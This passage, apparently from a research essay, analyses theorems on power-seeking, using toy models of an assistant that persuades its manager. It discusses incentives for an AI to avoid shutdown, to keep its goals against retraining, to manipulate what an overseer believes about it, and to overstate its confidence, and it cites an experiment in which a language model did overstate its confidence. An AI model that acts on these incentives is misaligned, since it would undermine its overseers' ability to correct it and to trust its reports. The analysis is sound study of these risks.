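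Suppose the assistant can settle the result by persuading the manager, or submit either of two proposals and leave her to decide, with a 50 per cent chance of approval (own illustration). Persuasion has a 37 per cent chance of being the best option, and each proposal has a 32 per cent chance. The bias therefore favours persuasion over either proposal, but the assistant will still most likely leave the decision to her. The bias would weaken or reverse if her reaction to persuasion were hard to foresee. Gallow similarly argues that a future without people might be more predictable, but a plan to bring about human extinction would depend on how people responded.

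Another bias is towards keeping one's own desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it can also care about whether its desires changed, the three possible results are a with its old desires, b with its old desires, and a with new ones. Keeping its desires leaves two of these open, so if their values are drawn independently from the same distribution, doing so is best with probability 2/3. An agent that does best by keeping its desires has a reason to influence an overseer who might otherwise retrain it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general idea, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

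The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow illustrates it with a game that offers one prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. With ten prizes of random value, taking the first is best for only one goal in ten, so the agent will probably wait.

An option that allows more choices later can still be dangerous. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a random agent that chooses a whole plan and sticks to it will probably play. This bias toward more choices is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will protect its own existence or its access to an overseer.

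Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would leave an agent with more choices. People who think for themselves keep presenting an agent with new decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer. The five-project model ignores this, since a manager who has been won over permits everything she permitted before and more. Suppose instead that the manager would come up with k further projects if left to think for herself, and that the assistant could not carry these out otherwise (own illustration). With distinct world-only rewards, influence is strictly better for 4/(5 + k) of the orbit, leaving her alone is strictly better for k/(5 + k), and the two tie for the remaining 1/(5 + k). Winning her over is therefore still better for most goals if she would think of two projects (4/7 against 2/7), but leaving her alone is better for most goals if she would think of six (6/11 against 4/11).

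## Does the result depend on how finely a mind is described?

In the five-project model, the manager's attitude has only two possible values. A real person's desires and beliefs can vary in countless ways, and the modeler must decide how many of those differences to include in the state.

Suppose that leaving a mind alone leads to one final state, while changing it lets the agent choose among m final states (own illustration). If the final states have distinct rewards, changing the mind is best for m/(m + 1) of each orbit of goals about minds, which is 5/6 when m is 5. Now suppose an assistant that leaves the manager's priorities alone can close the meeting with any of 1,000 pleasantries, and the state records which one she remembers. Leaving her priorities alone then leads to 1,000 final states, while changing them still leads to five. Changing them is best for only 5/1,005 of the orbit,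 or about 0.5 per cent. Recording the pleasantry reverses the tendency, although she permits the same projects as before.

| What the state records | Final states if left alone | Final states if won over | Goals that may depend on her mind and strictly favour influence | World-only goals that strictly favour influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her priorities and the project | 1 | 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| Also a pleasantry, if the assistant leaves her alone | 1,000 | 5 | 1/201 | 4/5 |
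| Also a pleasantry, whatever the assistant does | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5/6 | 4/5 |

Extra detail changes the count only if it divides one side more finely than the other. The result also depends on who controls the detail. If chance picks the pleasantry, leaving her alone is worth the average of 1,000 rewards, which is very close to 1/2 when the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best of the other five rewards exceeds 1/2 with probability 31/32, so influencing her is now better about 97 per cent of the time.

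Describing the manager's mind more finely does not affect world-only goals. The best reward available to the assistant depends on which projects it can get, and distinguishing a thousand versions of the manager's memory adds no projects.

Describing the world more finely changes the world-only figures. If project A had 1,000 versions and the manager permitted all of them from the start, influence would be strictly better for only 4/1,004 of the orbit and would tie for the rest. But however finely the projects were described, influence would never be worse, because she would still permit every version of A after the assistant had won her over.

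### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the same sensitivity to challenge the shutdown result. In the eight-state example, he replaces Off with Dreamland, a large region that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can move between any two states in one step. These states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough and the agent can also stay in any of its states, Dreamland contains a copy of each room. By Proposition 6.9, most goals then favour Dreamland over either room.

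If Dreamland has 93 states, for example, the environment has 100 in all (own illustration). For a very patient agent whose goal rewards just one state, entering Dreamland is best under 93 of the 100 possible goals, and entering a room is best under four. The other three goals reward Start or one of the halls, where the agent can't stay, so all its options tie.

Thorstad draws a dilemma from this. Defenders of the theorems can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the threat by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If an agent values a thousand ways of counting sheep about as much as one shutdown state, then the fact that shutdown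 is a single state is little evidence of whether the agent will avoid it.

The thousand pleasantries are the equivalent of Dreamland for goals about minds. A defender who accepts the first half of the dilemma would have to say that a developer can protect the manager's priorities by giving the assistant trivial choices about what the manager remembers. Those choices might satisfy an assistant whose goal came from a random shuffle of rewards, but they would not affect an assistant that wants project C, because the project still needs the manager's permission.

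The other reply can roughly preserve the original result. Suppose the pleasantries can raise the reward for leaving her alone by at most 0.01, and the underlying rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 (own illustration). The probability that influence is better then falls from 0.833 to no less than 0.823. But this calculation treats the thousand memories as nearly equivalent and the five outcomes of influence as entirely separate. If those five outcomes differed only in her private thoughts, an agent might find them nearly equivalent too. In the five-project model they involve different projects, and many goals would give an assistant reason to distinguish between them. So Thorstad is right that the number of states does not determine the result by itself. We first have to judge which differences matter to the agent.

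### A blog that nobody reads

Before Thorstad, a commenter on Turner's work had objected that POWER depends on arbitrary choices in the design of the state graph. Suppose a student writes about every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state. The graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and every state has the same POWER.

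With two possible actions at each step, for example, 1,024 different blogs are possible ten steps later, whatever the student has done so far. Each state at a given stage can therefore lead to the same number of endings. If rewards are independent draws from one distribution, no state's set of endings is better on average than another's.

Turner answers in *MDPs are not subjective* that a modeller can't choose the states freely. To train an agent, developers must decide how to encode what it observes and what it can do. In Pac-Man, the observations might be game screens and the actions might be numbers sent to the computer running the game. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and action, these encodings and the game's dynamics together determine the MDP. The suggestion that the "game over" state is secretly five googolplex different states is a factual claim about the encoding,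 and it is false. If it were true, designers could write reward functions that treat all those states differently, and Turner agrees that most goals would then favour immediate death.

A commenter on the same essay, posted under the title *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, argued that the subjectivity has only moved to the choice of encoding. If Pac-Man had just three states, for the start, the ghost and living happily ever after, going right would no longer seek power. The commenter suggested that the need for good performance rules out such a crude encoding, while the need for simplicity rules out the blog. Turner replied that the encoding need not be unique, because one can predict what an agent will do by considering the encodings developers might actually use and the goals they might give the agent under each. Turner found it plausible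 that the choice of encoding would rarely change the prediction much, but did not claim to have shown this.

This reply limits how many states of mind can count as separate outcomes. An office assistant receives the manager's messages and decisions, not her thoughts. If two of her possible attitudes always produce the same messages and decisions, the assistant encodes them identically, and a reward function defined on that encoding can't depend on which attitude she has. A thousand different pleasantries would count as a thousand outcomes only if her later behaviour revealed which one she remembered, or if the assistant kept its own transcript.

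### An overseer who remembers

A chat assistant usually keeps a transcript, and its overseer may remember much of what it says. Both work like the student's blog, and neither has to be added to the state artificially.

When a manager who was left alone approved project A whatever the assistant requested, the orbit split evenly once rewards could depend on the requests. If she remembers the request, the orbit splits evenly even when rewards depend only on final states (own illustration). Leaving her alone then leads to five final states, which all have project A but differ in what she remembers. Winning her over also leads to five, one for each project.

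Her memory has this effect because it changes which goals share an orbit, not what any particular assistant will do. For example, a world-only goal might give A a reward of 1 and the other projects rewards of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Six of the ten final states contain A, so the goal's orbit has 10!/6! = 5,040 members. Only 24 of these are world-only goals, and winning her over is strictly better under all 24. Across the whole orbit, the top reward is equally likely to come from winning her over or from not doing so.

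The split is even only if every action remains available whether the manager is influenced or left alone, and each action leaves a distinct memory. If the request form lists only the projects she currently permits, leaving her alone leads to one memory instead of five, and the share that favours influence returns to 5/6. The same happens if she ignores requests for the other projects so completely that she can't later tell them apart.

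Shutdown breaks the first requirement, because an agent that is off sends no more messages. Suppose the assistant can either accept shutdown now, or avoid it and send one of two messages in each of the next ten rounds. Accepting leads to one final state. If the overseer remembers only the last message, avoiding shutdown leads to two final states and is best for 2/3 of the orbit. If she remembers the whole sequence, the tendency to avoid shutdown is stronger, because avoiding it leads to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final states and is best for 1,024/1,025 of the orbit.

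The same contrast explains Turner's more general point that the tendency disappears when goals can depend on everything the agent does and observes. In a deterministic environment where the agent always has the same actions available, a permutation swaps the histories that follow one first action with those that follow another, so equally many goals favour each action. Turner says the resulting optimal behaviour looks like random twitching. If goals can depend only on what the agent observes, the tendency to avoid shutdown returns and can be extremely strong, because an agent that has lost control will observe the same thing whatever it tries to do.

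The difference depends on whether the description records actions that have no effect. A complete log includes the commands an agent issues after its body has been destroyed. Turner pointed out that a security camera or an overseer's memory would not record them. One commenter gave the example of a sales chatbot whose state is the full text of its exchange with a customer. If the text includes messages sent after the customer has closed the browser window, every state has the same POWER. If the exchange ends when the window closes, the chatbot can lose options, and most goals may again favour keeping the customer in the conversation.

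Even if POWER were equal, a particular chatbot could still endanger the customer. The commenter imagined one that maximises the customer's total payments and finds a message that manipulates the customer into helping it seize computers around the world. Turner answered that this is one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence concerns most of them. The two points are compatible, because adding a memory or transcript can mean that most reward functions in an orbit no longer favour seeking power, while manipulation remains just as profitable for this chatbot.

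### When the agent can't see what she thinks

An assistant that doesn't know the manager's attitude faces a partially observable environment. The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't cover such environments, but the retargetability results of Turner and Tadepalli can apply to them. Their theorem about expected utility requires a list of possible outcomes and a set of lotteries over them, but doesn't require the agent to observe the full state. An outcome can be visiting a state, following a whole trajectory or receiving a physical item.

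They apply this approach to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. They assign a reward to each screen the agent could see at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room than if it stays, so most assignments of rewards favour leaving. In the office example, the outcomes could be the possible sequences of the manager's replies. If there are finitely many replies and meetings, there are finitely many sequences, and the assistant doesn't need to know which beliefs produced them.

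Even where the results apply, the tendency can depend on what the agent believes. Suppose the assistant believes with probability q that the manager already cares about costs (own illustration). If she does, she permits all five projects; otherwise she approves A whatever the assistant requests. A speech about the budget wins over a manager who didn't care about costs, but it annoys one who did, so she approves only A.

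If the assistant requests its favourite project without saying anything first, it gets that project with probability q and otherwise gets A. If it gives the speech first, it gets its favourite with probability 1 − q. For the 4/5 of world-only goals that rank some other project above A, the speech is better when q is below 1/2 and worse when q is above 1/2. The manager would react the same way in both cases, and only the assistant's estimate of her attitude differs.

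Suppose it can first ask her what she cares about without giving anything up, and she answers truthfully. It can then give the speech only if she needs it, and be certain of getting any project. Unless q is 0 or 1, asking first is strictly better than either of the other plans for the same 4/5 of goals. More generally, learning something without giving anything up never removes any lottery from an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney relates this result to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. The case for learning what an overseer thinks is therefore more robust than the case for any particular attempt to change it.

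### People who respond irregularly

The proofs need an exact match between sets of options. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can break this match, and people produce a lot of that randomness.

Suppose that leaving the manager alone produces A for certain (own illustration). If the assistant tries to persuade her, it gets whichever project it requests with probability 0.91. Otherwise, one of nine mishaps occurs, each with probability 0.01, such as her cancelling the budget or handing the decision to a colleague. Relabelling outcomes can't turn a certainty into a lottery with ten possible results, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other, and the theorems can't be used to compare them.

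Direct counting confirms that the failure is real. There are 14 possible outcomes, counting A once, since these are world-only goals. Of the 14 goals that give one outcome 0 and all the others 1, nine have a mishap as the bad outcome, and for these the assistant should leave the manager alone. It should try persuasion only if the bad outcome is A, and its choices are equally good for the remaining four goals. Of the 14 goals that give one outcome 1 and all the others 0, persuasion is better for 13 and worse only if the good outcome is A. So most goals favour influence in the second orbit but not in the first.

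Averaging over goals hides this disagreement. If rewards are independent and uniform, persuasion is better with a probability of about 78 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without mishaps. Inexact copies therefore make little difference if we assume such a distribution, but the claim no longer holds for every orbit.

Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face options that inclusion or interiority can rank, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. He compares the results to theorems about free information or infinitely repeated games, which remain useful although real information is not free and real games end. How far we can trust such an idealisation depends on the size of the error. In the office example, mishaps move 0.09 of the probability away from the requested project, which lowers the expected reward by at most 0.09 times the range of rewards.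 If an assistant would gain more than this by persuading a perfectly predictable manager, it still does better by persuading the unpredictable one.

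## What if the overseer reacts to what the agent wants?

The mishaps in the last example were equally likely whatever the assistant wanted. But a manager who suspects that her assistant wants something she has refused may become harder to persuade, or may switch it off for trying to persuade her. The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't cover this case, because they hold the dynamics fixed while the goal varies. That assumption is reasonable for Pac-Man, where the ghosts chase the player the same way whether the player prefers cherries or apples.

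If the manager treats an agent that wants project C differently from one that wants A, swapping those two rewards changes the office as well as the goal. Turner and Tadepalli's expected-utility theorem likewise requires swaps that leave the set of options unchanged. If the options depend on the goal, the two agents choose from different sets, and we can't infer one's choice from the other's. Turner's model of correction is similarly restricted, because its overseer makes the same correction whatever the agent does.

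### Two kinds of risk

The five-project model can show the difference (own illustration). In this model, the manager permits only project A unless the assistant wins her over. The projects are worth 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in some order, and shutdown is worth 0. Trying to win her over now ends in shutdown with a fixed probability q. Otherwise it succeeds, and the assistant carries out its favourite project. The attempt is worth 1 − q on average, so the assistant should make it only if A is worth less.

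| Chance of shutdown (q) | Value of an attempt | Goals that strictly favour it, with shutdown worth 0 | Goals that strictly favour it, if shutdown's reward is permuted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3/5 | 23/30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/5 | 19/30 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The second column applies only when shutdown is worth 0. The dynamics are still the same for every goal. But the copy condition fails, as it did with the mishaps, because leaving the manager alone always produces A, while every attempt is a lottery. The figures therefore come from a direct count.

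The share in the last column never falls below half, because any goal that makes leaving the manager alone strictly better can be turned into one that favours the attempt. Such a goal must value A above shutdown. If those two rewards are swapped, an attempt that requests A is better than getting A for certain, because it may end in shutdown instead. But few developers would expect the goals that this result depends on. At q = 0.9, the goals that favour the attempt are exactly those that rank shutdown above A, and an assistant with such a goal talks to the manager mainly because she may switch it off.

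Now suppose the chance of shutdown is 1 minus the assistant's reward for A. An assistant that likes A best runs no risk, and one that values A at 0.2 faces an 80 per cent chance of shutdown. Since a successful attempt is worth 1, the attempt is worth the same on average as A, so the assistant is indifferent between them whatever its goal.

The average chance of shutdown across these goals is 0.4. If it were 0.4 for each goal, the attempt would be better for 2/5 of the goals, worse for 2/5 and equally good for the rest. So the number of goals for which the attempt is better depends on both the average risk and how the risk varies with the goal.

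Complete indifference also requires the manager to react very precisely. If she is five percentage points less likely to shut the assistant down than indifference requires (but never below 0), trying to win her over is strictly better under 4/5 of goals. If she is five points more likely to do so, leaving her alone is strictly better under every goal. In the second case, a goal that values A at 1 and C at 0.2 gives a 5 per cent chance of shutdown. If swapping the two rewards left that chance unchanged, the assistant would have a reason to win her over and carry out C. But the swap raises the chance to 85 per cent, so the attempt is worth only 0.15, less than the 0.2 the assistant gets from A.

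Turner and Tadepalli's general definition of retargetability can still apply because it covers any procedure that turns a goal into a choice, including one that combines the assistant's reasoning with the manager's reactions. But with the more suspicious manager, no permutation of these goals leads to persuasion, so the combined procedure is no more retargetable than a rule that always picks the ghost in Pac-Man.

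### Adding her beliefs about the agent to the state

A manager usually can't read an assistant's reward function, so she reacts to evidence about it, such as its past requests. The attitude state θ can therefore include her estimate b of how much the assistant values A, and the chance of shutdown can be 1 − b (own illustration). This rule is the same for every goal, so the dynamics are fixed again. All the goals in the count also start from the same state, which includes the same b. If b starts at 0.6, an immediate attempt is worth 0.6 under every goal and is strictly better than leaving her alone under 2/5 of them.

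But the assistant can now change b. Suppose it can first raise b to 1 by spending a conversation praising the current software. It can then win her over at no risk and carry out its favourite project. This sequence is strictly better than any alternative for 4/5 of the goals, the same share as in the original model. However, the assistant's first incentive is now to change what she thinks it wants instead of what she wants. If she lets an assistant she trusts choose projects by itself, it doesn't need to change her priorities at all.

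This incentive weakens as she becomes harder to fool. If the pretence ends in shutdown with probability p and otherwise works, the sequence is worth 1 − p. The assistant compares this with A and with the 0.6 it could expect from an immediate attempt. The sequence is strictly best for 4/5 of the goals at p = 0.1, for 3/5 at p = 0.3, and for none once p reaches 0.4.

The count of goals can cover an overseer who reacts to how an agent appears, but not one who reacts to what it really wants. If the manager had a tool that could detect the assistant's real aims, p would depend on the assistant's goal, and the dynamics would no longer be fixed. Writing the goal into the state as a readable record wouldn't help, because a permutation changes the rewards but leaves the starting state alone. Most goals in the orbit would then belong to agents whose records were wrong.

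### Overseers who expect agents to manage their beliefs

The example above assumed that praise for the current software always raises b. But a manager who knew that most goals would lead an agent to give such praise would learn little from it. How far a message changes her mind depends on which agents she expects to send it, so a model of how her beliefs change must first specify what strategy she expects. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which each side does as well as it can given the other's strategy, and the beliefs fit those strategies.

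*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports high or low confidence before a user decides whether to give it a task. The agent may be honest or strategic, and more or less able. It earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The state of the game is the user's belief about the agent's honesty and ability. If success is worth r to her, doing the task herself costs e and the fee is c, she should delegate when the chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r. With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.7 (own illustration).

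They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-period game. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck when a failure followed a high report. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence without harming its reputation. If the agent cares little enough about the second period, exaggerating is its only best response. The agent may also understate its confidence. The user sees how it performs only if she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can hide this by getting her to turn it down. The agent understates its confidence only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority.

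Arghal and colleagues also used a language model as the agent and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that its reporting eliminates 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Information missing from the reports accounts for 71 per cent of this loss, so even a user who understands exactly how the agent reports can recover only the other 29 per cent.

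All the strategic agents in this game have the same goal of earning fees. The result therefore shows that one commercially plausible goal rewards managing an overseer's beliefs, but not how many goals do. Those goals can be counted within an equilibrium, because the user responds to reports and results without seeing the agent's goal, so agents with different goals face the same dynamics. But those dynamics depend on the mix of agents she expects. If the office manager learned that 4/5 of goals favour persuading her, she might stop listening, and that fraction would no longer be correct for her office.

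An overseer can be cautious without checking constantly. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as reduced monitoring in a population where successful strategies spread. One strategy cooperates until its partner relaxes oversight, then defects, which the paper compares to an AI that appears aligned only while its developers are watching. The paper finds that partners who still check occasionally after coming to trust someone succeed in a wide range of interactions, even in competition with this strategy.

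An agent's control over its overseer's beliefs can also benefit the overseer. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) gives a person and an AI the same reward but different private information. In one example, a warehouse robot can tell that a fast grasp will topple a rack, but its operator can't. A hazardous grasp has a reward of −840 and a safe one 430. The operator believes there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so she expects a reward of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow the grasp even if the robot asked her to check. Asking would only reduce the reward by another 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking and topples the rack.

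The overseer would stop the grasp if she understood the robot's request as a sign of danger, or if she put the chance of a hazard above about 34 per cent. In Tong's model, beliefs carry over from one round to the next, though nothing physical does, so a robot that asks now can make her more willing to intervene later. Like the strategic agent of Arghal and colleagues, the robot has a reason to change her beliefs, but because it shares her reward, its reason is to make them more accurate.

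Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove that an agent's wish for autonomy is safe for an overseer who also adapts, under two conditions. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can intervene only if the agent asks. The first condition is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which, when one player changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as one shared function does. The second is that being asked more often brings the person no separate benefit. Under these conditions, if the agent does better by acting without asking, the shared function can't have fallen, so the person can't be worse off.

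Designers can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same reward. If each also has a private reward of up to κ per step in either direction, the person's loss can be as large as 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 400κ at γ = 0.99. Overman and Bayati tested the shared version on a grid where a fixed policy would walk through lava. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players' rates of intervention eventually fell from about 50 to 28.2 per cent. They also tested it on tasks with software tools, but used a language model as the overseer. The guarantee applies to a reward that designers have chosen. It doesn't cover most goals in an orbit, because permuting the agent's rewards while leaving the person's alone would usually break the potential structure.

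### Holding the person fixed

Some models don't require finding an equilibrium because they limit how the person can react. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot whose objective is to increase people's power. The robot treats people's beliefs about one another as fixed and assumes that each person prepares for the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. The state records the robot's promises, so a person's expectations of the robot enter the dynamics through a public record rather than through her private beliefs about it. Each promise rules out some actions and can only improve her worst case, which gives the robot a reason to make promises. Heitzig and Potham chose the worst-case assumption for this incentive, not for its realism.

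*Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) extends POWER to two agents, a human and an AI, who move around a grid. Its experiments hold the human's policy fixed.

1. They draw a reward function for each agent. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every joint state, meaning every pair of positions.
2. They find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random.
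3. They freeze the human's policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions. An agent's POWER at a joint state is the normalised average of the future reward it earns from there.

The experiment varies how closely the two agents' goals match by giving them the same reward function with some probability and two independently drawn ones otherwise. This probability equals the correlation between their rewards. On a grid of nine cells, the correlation between the agents' POWER across joint states is 1 when their rewards are identical and about −0.5 when their rewards are independent. It rises to zero when the reward correlation reaches about 0.2.

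They then used independent rewards in a 31-cell maze, which has 961 joint states if the agents can occupy the same cell and 930 if they can't.

| Discount rate | POWER correlation, agents can share a cell | POWER correlation, agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When neither agent can pass through the other, short-sighted agents both have less POWER in neighbouring cells, so they share an interest in keeping apart, which reduces the conflict. For far-sighted agents, the same rule makes the conflict worse, because the AI can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER is highest in exactly the positions where it can do this. Harris and Suo noticed that the effect appeared fairly abruptly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

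They call the general pattern instrumental misalignment by default: agents with unrelated final goals tend to value opposite situations as means to those goals. Some of this conflict arises because the rewards depend on both positions, so each agent cares where the other stands. If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could share cells, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation over all 961 joint states would be exactly zero.

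The conflict is also largely one-sided when the agents can share cells. The human has less POWER when the AI is in a position with more options, but the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is. A negative correlation therefore doesn't show that the AI would gain by confining the human. The corridor is better evidence that it would, though Harris and Suo describe their findings as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

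The human's goal varies between draws, but the AI can't change it within a draw. The human's policy is also fixed and doesn't respond to the AI's goal, so for each human policy the dynamics are the same whatever the AI's goal, as in the original theorems. The human's POWER measures how well a policy learned beside a randomly moving AI performs against an AI that has optimised against that policy. A human who could adapt to the AI's policy would do at least as well if that policy stayed the same, but the AI would then have a reason to change it. The joint states include only positions, so the AI can block the corridor but can't persuade the human to stay there.

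## Which particular goals give an agent a reason to change someone's preferences?

Developers usually have one goal in mind for a system and want to know whether that goal would give it a reason to change what people want. They can't learn this by counting how many goals would, so researchers have developed other tools for tracing how a single goal's reward depends on a person's attitude.

### A causal test for one goal

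*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph of the agent's decision, its utility and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a system recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks.

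An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if controlling X is a means of earning utility. The incentive is present when, for every optimal policy, changing only X to the value it would have had under some other decision d would change the agent's expected utility.

Suppose a political post agitates the user and an apolitical post leaves them calm, with these chances of a click (own illustration):

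| Post | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The political post is optimal because it earns 0.7, while the apolitical post earns 0.5. If the user saw the political post but stayed calm, the post would earn only 0.4. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on the user's opinions.

An agent can have a control incentive on someone's preferences even when leaving them unchanged is optimal. If agitated users clicked on political posts with probability 0.45, showing the apolitical post would be optimal and the user would stay calm. The recommender would still have a control incentive on the user's opinions, because an agitated user would click on the apolitical post less often.

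Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows a control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Here one such path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the clicks. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the posts can't change them, so they aren't on such a path. A path means only that some choice of probabilities would create the incentive. The graph doesn't show whether the real probabilities do, or how strong the incentive is.

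Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. With the figures above, the model would predict 0.4 clicks for the political post and 0.5 for the apolitical one, so the recommender would choose the apolitical post. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on before being influenced. If it were trained on clicks that earlier posts had influenced, the reward would reflect that influence. One remedy is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

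This analysis covers one goal and one variable, and doesn't show how common such goals are. It doesn't depend on permutations, exact copies or irreversible choices, but someone has to know the causal graph. The theorem covers only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

In the five-project model, for example, the decision is the assistant's complete plan. A path runs from the plan through the manager's attitude to the finished project, so the graph allows a control incentive for any goal that depends on the project. The rewards determine whether that incentive is present. An assistant that ranks C first would not get C if the manager's attitude stayed the same, but one that ranks A first gets A either way. With distinct world-only rewards, the incentive is present for the same 4/5 of goals that strictly favour influence. The causal analysis correctly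 identifies these goals, but calculating the fraction requires counting them.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines a related notion of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with another action, were that action guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intends to collect the money. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that intention passes the same path test as a control incentive, although it concerns the reasons for an agent's actual choice rather than what optimal policies could gain from control.

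They also describe a recommender rewarded for watch time. Its user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their taste in comedy or drama. Showing addictive videos and showing what the user likes both earn the maximum reward, so this goal gives the recommender a reason to keep the user watching but no reason to prefer one method over the other.

### When influence starts to pay

Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of an incentive for influence. They compare the person's attitudes over time with how those attitudes would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes that development, even by accident. A system rewarded only for acting at random has no control incentive on anyone's attitudes, but it would have an incentive for influence under this definition if its random actions changed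 them.

In their main example, Bob at first doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he returns to his original attitude. He rates the system's actions as follows.

| Bob's attitude | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

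Under real-time reward, Bob's attitude at each step determines the reward for that step. Showing him conspiracy theories for H steps gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other H − 1 steps, a total of 100(H − 2). Doing nothing gives 10H. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so doing nothing is better. Over three, they are 100 and 30, and influence remains better for any longer interaction. If the interaction never ends and the system discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step, influence gives −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) and doing nothing gives 10/(1 − γ), so influence is better when γ exceeds 0.55.

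Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues generalises this pattern. It covers finite, deterministic environments in which a person has two possible attitudes and can't go back to the first after leaving it. If some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person's attitude. This is because the reward lost in bringing about the change is fixed, while the gain grows with every further step. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can return to his original attitude, but the same trade-off applies to him.

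The theorem compares a person's ratings under different attitudes, and those ratings may not be comparable. In another of the paper's examples, a person first rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Inaction is better by 5 under both attitudes. But over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Real-time reward favours a change that neither version of the person wants, because the second version rates both options 20 points higher.

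One defense of real-time reward is that if the ratings are right, the influenced person really is better off. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes ratings can be added up over time and compared between attitudes, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Bob can't protect himself by exaggerating his objection. If he rated conversion at −10,000, Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

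Shortening the horizon removes Bob's problem but can create others. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but disillusions them later, so a recommender that optimizes only the next step would choose it. A longer horizon would take the disillusionment into account. In a more contrived example, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 for each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

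It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender that chooses one video at a time might still choose each by the predicted watch time of the whole session, including what the user watches afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers keep deploying and retraining such a system, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the best long-term policy, including any influence on users that policy involves.

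*MONA* (2025) applies the path test to a training method that limits each action to its immediate consequences. The method rewards the agent at each step for the immediate result and for an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on every later state and reward, but an agent trained this way has them only on the state its action produces and on the two rewards for that step. It would therefore have no reason to spend ten conversations winning over a manager, though it might still have a reason to flatter her in the message she is about to rate.

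### Which version of a person should judge?

Since real-time reward and short horizons both have problems, Carroll and colleagues compare several other objectives. One test case, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a man named Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could encourage him to start, but once he lived as a poet, he would dislike it.

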